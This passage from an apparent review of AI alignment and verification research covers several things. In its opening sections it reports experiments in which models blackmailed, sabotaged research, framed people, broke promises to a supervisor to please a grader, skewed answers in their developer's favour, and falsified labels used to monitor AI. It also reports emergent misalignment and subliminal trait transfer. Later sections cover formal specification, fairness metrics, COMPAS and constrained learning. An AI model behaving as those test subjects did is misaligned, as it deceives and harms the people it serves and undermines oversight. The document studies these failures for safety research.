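*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that this approach can work. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

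A much smaller set of conversations, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. The researchers had a model invent dilemmas based on sections of Anthropic's constitution, draft an answer to each, and rewrite the answer to fit the relevant section more closely. The misconduct rate was 1% with the rewriting step and 19% without it. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

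These results show that models can apply a standard learned from data in situations that the examples never covered. Reinforcement learning on good conduct can have similarly broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded chosen beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including outside the areas they trained on.

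But the standard itself came from the people who wrote the constitution or chose the traits. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the written standard. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Models trained on different specifications could adopt different values even after identical fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values, much as a lender's records can be compatible with two verdicts on fairness. The method also works for other values, such as concern for animals, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) promotes with similar documents. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad aims could use such techniques, and leave open which values a model should have.

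### Traits that nobody chose

A model can also learn more from its training data than the developer intended. In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models went on to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts, although the training examples contained only code. This effect, in which narrow training produces broad misbehavior, is called emergent misalignment.

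In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and found that adding good examples to the training data can hide the problem. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. But when the prompt also asked the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was 22% for a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also left misconduct that coding cues could trigger. Both remedies did reduce misconduct overall, so they may still be worth using.

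Tice and colleagues report that the documents about well-behaved AI also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Inspecting the fine-tuning data may not be enough to predict the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. This suggests that the outcome also depends on what the model learned earlier.

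In emergent misalignment, an inspector could at least find the insecure code. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass between models through data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. For example, they told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes came to name cats as its favourite animal. They found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

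Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for the GPT models. If the explanation is right, a developer might avoid the problem by using a different training method, but an inspector who saw only the numbers would still not know whether they were safe to use.

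Unintended traits also appear in commercial products. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on *Conditional misalignment*, describes an experiment in which Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when users said they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

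Reinforcement learning raises a related problem. If the grader always rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developer wants. More training of the same kind cannot separate the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

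In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. The difference in how often the two copies broke the promise measures how far the model follows the grader rather than the leadership.

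The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when they said it wanted honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

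Højmark and colleagues repeated the honesty experiment with trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later versions again followed the grader more when its preference conflicted with someone else's. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend toward following the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

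All the evidence about how this tendency develops comes from a single run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. So the study does not show that every model trained this way will behave like the late version, or that safety training would fail to correct it. But it does show that a low rate of promise-breaking can depend on what the model has learned about its grader, and a tester who saw only the 9% rate could easily mistake it for a commitment to honesty.

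### From a lower rate to a certificate

A developer can also lower a model's misconduct score on a test without improving the model much. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations resembling their test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate audits, which made the remaining misconduct harder to detect. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0% on the test, but they warn that this score does not guarantee safety in every situation. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

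Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that a perfect score on one set of questions may not carry over to others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They asked the model eight general questions 100 times each and found no misaligned answers. From those 800 answers, a tester could correctly report with 95% confidence that the average failure rate on the eight questions is below 0.4%. Yet when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A tester who did not know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

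## How is "fair" or "safe" turned into a constraint that can be checked?

Before anyone can test whether a car is safe or a lender's model is fair, someone has to restate that aim as a specification precise enough to check. The form of the specification limits the kind of evidence that can support it. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties that researchers try to verify in neural networks. Most of these properties take one of four forms.

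### The main forms of specification

The simplest form is a condition on every input in a set:

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

Here $P$ picks out the inputs that the specification covers, and $Q$ is the condition that the output $f(x)$ must meet. A common example is robustness. If a network correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign, it must give the same label to every image that differs from the photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. A single input that breaks this rule, called a counterexample, is enough to show that the network does not satisfy the specification. The developer has to decide which changes should not affect the output, and this depends on the task. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a dented car. The dent should not affect the output of a network that detects cars on the road, but it should affect the output of one that inspects cars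 for defects.

Other specifications limit a rate or an average:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big(f \text{ fails on } x\big) \le 0.001$$

$D$ is the source of the inputs, such as daytime journeys on German motorways. This specification allows one failure in 1,000, so a single failure does not show that the system violates it.

A specification can also compare two inputs:

$$\forall x, x':\; S(x,x') \Rightarrow R\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

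The loan model's monotonicity has this form. $S$ holds when the second applicant differs from the first only in having a higher income, and $R$ holds when the second applicant's predicted risk is no higher than the first's. An auditor can't detect a violation from a single decision, because a violation is a relation between two decisions. Computer scientists call such conditions hyperproperties.

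Conditions over time use temporal logic, which adds symbols for "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Seshia and colleagues write the rule for an emergency braking system as

$$G\,[\,\text{car moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(\text{car}, \text{obstacle}) > \Delta\,]$$

where $G$ means "at every moment" and $\Delta$ is the minimum distance. Engineers can combine time with probability. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) applies a translation tool called FRET to requirements for an aircraft's sensors. One requirement is that whenever something enters the runway during automatic take-off, the system must detect it at the next time step with probability above 0.99. Another asks for detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%", presumably a slip for 99%. A detector that missed 98 of every 100 intrusions would satisfy the requirement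 as written.

The table shows which methods suit each form.

| Form | Proof | Random testing | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input in a set | Suitable, if the network is small enough | Can find a counterexample but not rule one out | Detects violations that it can measure |
| Rate or average | Needs a mathematical description of the source of inputs | Suitable, at a stated confidence level | Can estimate the rate once outcomes are known |
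| Two inputs | Suitable, by analysing two copies of the network | Can find a violating pair but not rule one out | Must also run the network on an altered input |
| Over time | Needs a model of the whole system and its surroundings | Can bound the share of simulated runs that fail | Suitable for detecting a violation as it happens |

### Writing a specification for a verifier

A verifier, a program that tries to prove a specification, needs the formula in a language it can read. Most neural network verifiers use a language called VNN-LIB, in which a query describes a counterexample to the property. If the verifier shows that no input fits that description, it has proved the property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises this arrangement because whoever writes the query has to restate "every applicant satisfies the property" as "no applicant violates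 it" by hand.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network with one input and one output, so it could not directly express a comparison between two applicants. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that researchers worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one file, so they verified a different file from the one in use. The language also lacked a formal grammar, and different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of it.

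Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query. For a simplified loan model with two inputs, income and debts, the core of a query could read as follows.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output P float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Q float32 [1,1]))
(assert (>= B[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (== B[0,1] A[0,1]))
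(assert (> Q[0,0] P[0,0]))
```

A query can use the same file for networks `f` and `g` and describe a pair of applicants in which `B` earns at least as much as `A` and has the same debts, but gets a higher predicted risk. If no such pair exists within the stated input limits, the network is monotonic in income. A query can also declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which helps a developer check that retraining has not changed some behaviour. It can set conditions on values inside a network too.

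The label `float32` fixes the type of number. Computers round their arithmetic, but many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, so they can "prove" a property that the running network violates. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. In version 2.0, an author who accepts the risk of unsoundness must say so by using the type `real`.

Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that every problem set in the main track came with a version in the new format, and that the competing tools could handle most of them. The organisers also stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the stated input range, because loosening the range changes the specification. VNN-LIB still has no symbols for probability or time, so it cannot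 directly express a failure rate or a rule such as "always keep 5 metres away".

### Treating similar people alike

Comparing pairs of inputs gives one natural definition of fairness, known as individual fairness: similar people should receive similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork and colleagues, states it as

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x,y)$$

The model $M$ gives each person a probability of each outcome, $D$ measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and $d$ measures how different the people are. If $d$ is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. As with monotonicity, a model that treats everybody the same satisfies the condition, so the developer looks for the most accurate model that satisfies it.

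The formula does not define what makes two people similar. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that the people who set the policy have the difficult task of defining the distance. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to rely on a human arbiter instead. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that even with an agreed distance, no method based on sampling can guarantee the condition for every pair.

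In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) replaced the distance with a rule that people can read. In their main example, two people are similar if they match in every category except race and each numerical attribute, such as income, differs by at most a set amount $\alpha$. They then proved, for one person at a time, that everyone similar to that person would get the same decision. Using the rule during training raised the number of people they could certify by up to 72.6%.

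No useful model could pass this test for everybody. A chain of small steps in income can link a refused applicant to an approved one, and the decision has to change somewhere along the chain. The model will fail the test for people near that point even if race plays no part. The test can also miss discrimination. If the data include postcode as a category, two people from different postcodes never count as similar, so a model that uses postcode as a stand-in for race could still pass.

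### Three ways to compare groups

Most legal and public argument about fairness concerns groups. Suppose a tool labels defendants as high risk if it predicts that they will reoffend. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the tool flags a person and $Y=1$ mean that the person reoffends, and let $A$ be the person's group. Three measures of group fairness are common.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
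|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)$ |
| Equal error rates | The share of non-reoffenders flagged (false positive rate) and the share of reoffenders missed (false negative rate) | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A)$ and $\Pr(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A)$ |
| Equal predictive value | The share of flagged people who reoffend | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A)$ |

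Equal error rates are the condition that Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds. Auditors often relax demographic parity to a ratio. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

These measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, where the base rate is the share of people who reoffend. For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In both, the tool flags 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

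| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool is equally reliable in both groups by two measures, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label in the first group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from an identity. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, the tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$, where FNR is the false negative rate. Dividing by the predictive value, PPV, gives everyone flagged, and subtracting the correct flags leaves $pN(1-\text{FNR})(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives. Dividing these by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the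 false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but $p$ is not, the false positive rate (FPR) must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. A court could instead require an FPR of 20% in both groups. The tool would then flag 160 reoffenders and 160 others in the second group, so people labeled high-risk would have an 80% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

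Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The tool flags a share $\text{FPR} + p(1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR})$ of each group, where $p$ is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, these shares can be equal only if the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that only random selection satisfies both constraints.

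Many tools give a probability rather than a label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions on such scores. The first, calibration within groups, means for example that 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3 reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

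A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$. If reoffenders average $a$ and non-reoffenders average $b$, then $pa + (1-p)b = p$, which rearranges to

$$(1-p)\,b = p\,(1-a)$$

When prediction is imperfect, $a$ is below 1 and $p/(1-p)$ equals $b/(1-a)$. If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be too. The argument doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so the theorem also applies to a judge's estimates.

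Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a proposal to keep the score calibrated and equalise error rates later, when someone turns scores into decisions. But if this means setting a different threshold for each group, two people with the same score can receive different decisions. The paper also cites evidence that several measures can be achieved together if small violations are allowed, especially with accurate models. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem that limits this option. The smaller the permitted violations, the closer the situation must be to perfect prediction or equal base rates.

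Adjusting the data to equalise base rates does not remove the problem either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites hiring research in which this appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but separate audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### The COMPAS dispute

These measures became publicly controversial in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool made by Northpointe, was racially biased. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the following two years, treating any score above 4 as higher risk.

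| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White defendants who did not reoffend to have been scored as higher risk. Black defendants were also 45% more likely to receive such a score after the journalists controlled for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender.

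Northpointe replied that the predictive values were similar, so a high score meant much the same for both groups. The researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found COMPAS well calibrated. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown the tool was biased.

Both sides described the same tool correctly by their own measures. Chouldechova's identity shows that equal predictive value made some difference in error rates unavoidable with these base rates, but not that the difference had to be this large. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for White defendants. Applying the identity to ProPublica's counts attributes a factor of about 1.6 to the base rates. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which contributes a factor of 1.4. Its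 slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants partly offsets these two factors.

Critics also thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at a cutoff of 7 as well. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious error in the data processing, which had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders distort base rates and predictive values more than error rates, because analysts calculate error rates separately for people who reoffended and people who did not.

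Both sides of the dispute also accepted arrests as the outcome to predict, although police do not patrol all neighbourhoods equally. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a tool calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to crime.

How much the error rates matter depends on how a court uses the score. Chouldechova analysed a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. If those penalties were three years and one year, then at ProPublica's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than their White counterparts. If a high score led to extra support instead, the same imbalance would give these Black defendants more help.

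### Properties that resist definition

An auditor can count the quantities that fairness measures refer to, but a specification for a neural network that processes camera images has to refer to what is in the picture. Nobody knows how to write "the image contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to specify a task that imitates human perception. One reason, according to Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, is that a definition of a stop sign would have to cover every possible position, shape, colour and angle, and anyone who had such a definition could program it directly without machine learning.

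Rewriting the requirement in formal notation does not by itself solve this. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) starts from "Detect pedestrians reliably" and arrives at

$$G\big((\text{dist} < 30 \wedge \text{is\_ped}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf} > 0.8)\big)$$

In words, whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. The distance, deadline and confidence are now exact, but $\text{is\_ped}$ still stands for "pedestrian", which remains undefined. Its value has to come from something other than the network, such as a human label, a simulator or another sensor.

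One way to avoid this difficulty is to specify the whole vehicle's behaviour. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object, which needs no definition of a pedestrian. A proof must then also cover the car's surroundings, and they concede that it may be impossible even to list all the relevant features of city traffic. Engineers therefore often rely on simulators, where the position of every pedestrian is known. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit that searches simulated scenes for failures.

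Failures found this way can improve the requirements. In *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a detector consistently missed children in five simulated runs with moderate fog and sometimes detected adults late. The researchers treat such results as classes of obstacle that call for more specific requirements, such as one for detecting small pedestrians in poor visibility. The five runs showed that a requirement about "pedestrians" in general was too vague, though they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

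Xie and colleagues propose using a second network as the definition. They train a network $g$ only to recognise stop signs, and then verify a driving network $f$ against the rule

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

Existing verifiers can handle this, but a proof shows only that the car slows down whenever $g$ detects a sign. If both networks miss a sign covered in snow, the rule still holds. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training $g$ on different data, preferably with a different design. This makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

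A reference image can also save an engineer from having to define a hazard such as fire. With the method in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), the engineer can require a robot to avoid any state that resembles a given picture of a fire. A trained network converts the picture and the camera's view into lists of numbers and compares them, so what counts as a resemblance depends on how that network was trained.

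### Who chooses the constraint

The theorems narrow the options but don't determine which measure to use. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a measure based on how the tool will be used. For a screening test that leads to a second look, missed cases may matter most. For detention, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, so false positive rates should be equal across groups. For a score that a doctor interprets, calibration matters most. This advice is sensible, but it would not have ended the COMPAS dispute. COMPAS gave scores to judges who were deciding about detention, so the advice would support both calibration and equal false positive rates.

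Letting developers choose the fairness measure creates a conflict of interest. When base rates differ, almost any tool will fail some reasonable measure, and a developer who chooses after seeing the results can report one that the tool passes. This supports Levy and Perl's view that a public authority should set the threshold before testing. Ruoss and colleagues also assume that a regulator defines who counts as similar and that companies build models that respect the definition.

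An authority still needs help from people who understand the system and people affected by its mistakes. RBC Borealis' *Machine Learning Certification* recommends choosing thresholds with everyone who has a stake in the project, but says there is little guidance on how to do so or how to explain what a threshold means in practice. Without such guidance, people may choose a threshold because it is conventional. The four-fifths rule, for example, began as a standard for American employers, and researchers now apply it in many other fields, where no comparable authority may have decided that 80% is acceptable.

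Delegation is hardest to justify when the specification is a neural network. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could supply official networks for concepts such as stop signs. People can argue whether a false positive rate of 5% is too high, but they cannot read a network's weights to find out which signs the regulator left out.

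## Can a model be trained to satisfy a constraint?

Once a developer has a specification, they can train the model to satisfy it as well as to predict accurately. The most common method only penalizes violations, while the strictest makes them impossible.

### Penalties and limits

The common method adds a penalty to the loss. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, its loss is $(w-3)^2$ and the constraint is $w \le 1$. Without the constraint, the best choice is $w = 3$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, training minimises

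$$(w-3)^2 + \lambda\,(w-1)$$

This expression is lowest at $w = 3 - \lambda/2$. A weight of 2 gives $w = 2$, which breaks the constraint. A weight of 4 gives $w = 1$, the best permitted value. A weight of 6 gives $w = 0$, which satisfies the constraint but raises the loss from 4 to 9.

The developer has no direct way of knowing that the right weight is 4. If the loss were $10(w-3)^2$, the right weight would be 40, although the constraint would be the same. *Learning under requirements* (Chamon, 2024) points out that the weight depends on the data, whereas the limit comes from the requirement. Penalties also weaken the usual guarantees about new data, because those guarantees cover the sum of loss and penalty, which can be low even when the constraint is broken if the loss is very small.

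Constrained training has the algorithm search for the weight. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the model's average loss, $g(\theta)$ the average of whatever the constraint limits, and $c$ the limit. The Lagrangian combines them:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \ell(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(g(\theta) - c\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now called a multiplier, and the algorithm alternates between two steps:

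1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and train the model to minimise $L$.
2. Measure how far the model exceeds the limit, and replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(g(\theta) - c)\big)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

The multiplier rises while the model breaks the constraint and falls while the model satisfies it with a margin. With $\eta = 1$ and a multiplier that starts at 0, the example proceeds as follows.

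| Round | Multiplier | Value of $w$ after training | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The excess halves each round but never reaches zero, so whenever a developer stops training, the model still violates the constraint slightly.

The final multiplier also measures how fast the loss would fall if the developer relaxed the constraint. Here the multiplier is 4, so relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.1 would lower the loss by roughly 4 times 0.1, from 4 to 3.61.

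### How much data a constraint needs

A model may respect a limit on its training data and exceed it on new cases. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, studied how many examples prevent this. Their theorem asks for about

$$N = C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, $C$ is a constant, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the available models are. The formula for learning without constraints is the same, so by this result a constraint does not make learning need noticeably more data. However, the developer needs this many examples for each requirement. A limit on the error rate for a small minority needs that many members of the minority.

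The theorem guarantees a model that is "approximately feasible". If the constraint limits an average, the true average may exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$. If the constraint applies to every case, it may fail in up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a lender's model could count a higher income against one applicant in 100. This guarantee is too weak for the loan certificate described earlier, which allowed no exceptions.

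The theorem assumes that losses are bounded and that the developer can find the most accurate model that satisfies the constraints on the training data. Even under these assumptions, it does not always hold. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with two candidate models, in which the better one meets two limits exactly. Chance variation in the sample always makes that model appear to break one limit or the other, so training rejects it however many examples there are. Loosening both limits by slightly more than the sampling error would let training accept it, but developers can rarely estimate that error closely. Chamon's later slides accordingly state that a class of models can be learnable without constraints but not with them, though they treat the two kinds of learnability as nearly equivalent under mild conditions.

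Finding the best constrained neural network is usually impractical, so the more useful theorems concern the alternating method. They assume that at least one available model satisfies the constraints by some margin. If that margin is very small, the multipliers can become very large and the guarantee on accuracy very loose. The theorems also assume that the available networks are varied enough for one of them to approximate any weighted average of the others' outputs.

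The 2020 version requires losses that are convex, or bowl-shaped, in the model's output, which excludes simple counts such as a false positive rate. Chamon and colleagues removed this requirement for classification problems, provided that no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data. A network can still represent only a limited range of functions, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove. In the 2020 paper this error affects only accuracy, but in a bound from Chamon's slides it also loosens the constraint.

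### Experiments with fairness and robustness

Chamon and Ribeiro first trained a small network on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a constraint, about 8% of its predictions on the test data changed when they reversed the person's recorded gender. With a constraint on each case, 0.1% changed. They acknowledge that removing gender from the data would have achieved this too, so the multipliers are the more interesting result. Each person in the training data had a multiplier, and almost 96% of the multipliers ended at zero. The people with the largest multipliers were disproportionately married, non-white and born outside the United States, which suggests that the network's treatment of gender was linked to other characteristics.

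On the COMPAS data, the unconstrained network changed 21.4% of its predictions when the researchers reversed gender, and 28.8% when they also swapped African-American and Caucasian. Constraints on the average change brought both figures to nearly zero and lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.9%. The constraints did not require equal error rates, which were the subject of ProPublica's complaint, so a network could satisfy them and still have unequal error rates.

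The robustness experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. An ordinary network classified 93.5% of them correctly. The researchers then attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction increases the error. When each pixel could change by up to 4% of its range, the network got every picture wrong. Training with a limit on the loss under attack gave a network with 88% accuracy on clean pictures and 85% on attacked ones, but its accuracy fell to 9% when the permitted change doubled. Training against a range of attack strengths gave about 87% on clean pictures and 67% under changes of up to 12%.

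These figures were measured against one method of attack, and a different attack might do more damage. Chamon and colleagues also needed two to five times as many passes over the CIFAR-10 photographs as ordinary training against attacks requires. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, which no fixed penalty weight could have reproduced.

### Refusing to return a model

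A guarantee about a training method does not tell a developer whether one particular network satisfies the constraint. Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series, include a test of the finished model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, define them by a condition on the whole algorithm $a$, which takes data $D$ and returns a model:

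$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $g$ is the user's measure of undesirable behaviour, positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability of returning an unacceptable model. The probability refers to the random draw of the data. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. In candidate selection, it uses the first part to choose a model that predicts well and seems likely to pass the test.
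3. In the safety test, it uses the second part to compute an upper bound on $g$ at confidence level $1-\delta$. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the method, explains that splitting the data prevents the choice of model from biasing the test. The guarantee holds however badly the algorithm chose its candidate, and a poor choice only makes the algorithm more likely to return no model. In practice, candidate selection reuses the same data many times and so overestimates the candidate's chance of passing the test. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) therefore doubles the width of the confidence interval during candidate selection, and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial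 Inference* (2025) also recommends widening it.

The option to refuse is essential because users can ask for the impossible. For example, UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the 2019 paper, notes that a user may demand several definitions of fairness that cannot all be satisfied at once, or a very high confidence level with very little data.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their average grades over three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The researchers required the gap to stay within 0.05 points, with about 95% confidence. Both versions of their algorithm met this requirement and always returned a model. In a second test, on predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0,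 their algorithms reliably enforced five definitions of fairness, while two competing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one.

The insulin experiment used a computer simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes. The task was to adjust the rule that calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than under the existing rule. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that broke this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a rule in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The constraint is relative, so a dangerous rule would satisfy it if the existing rule were equally dangerous.

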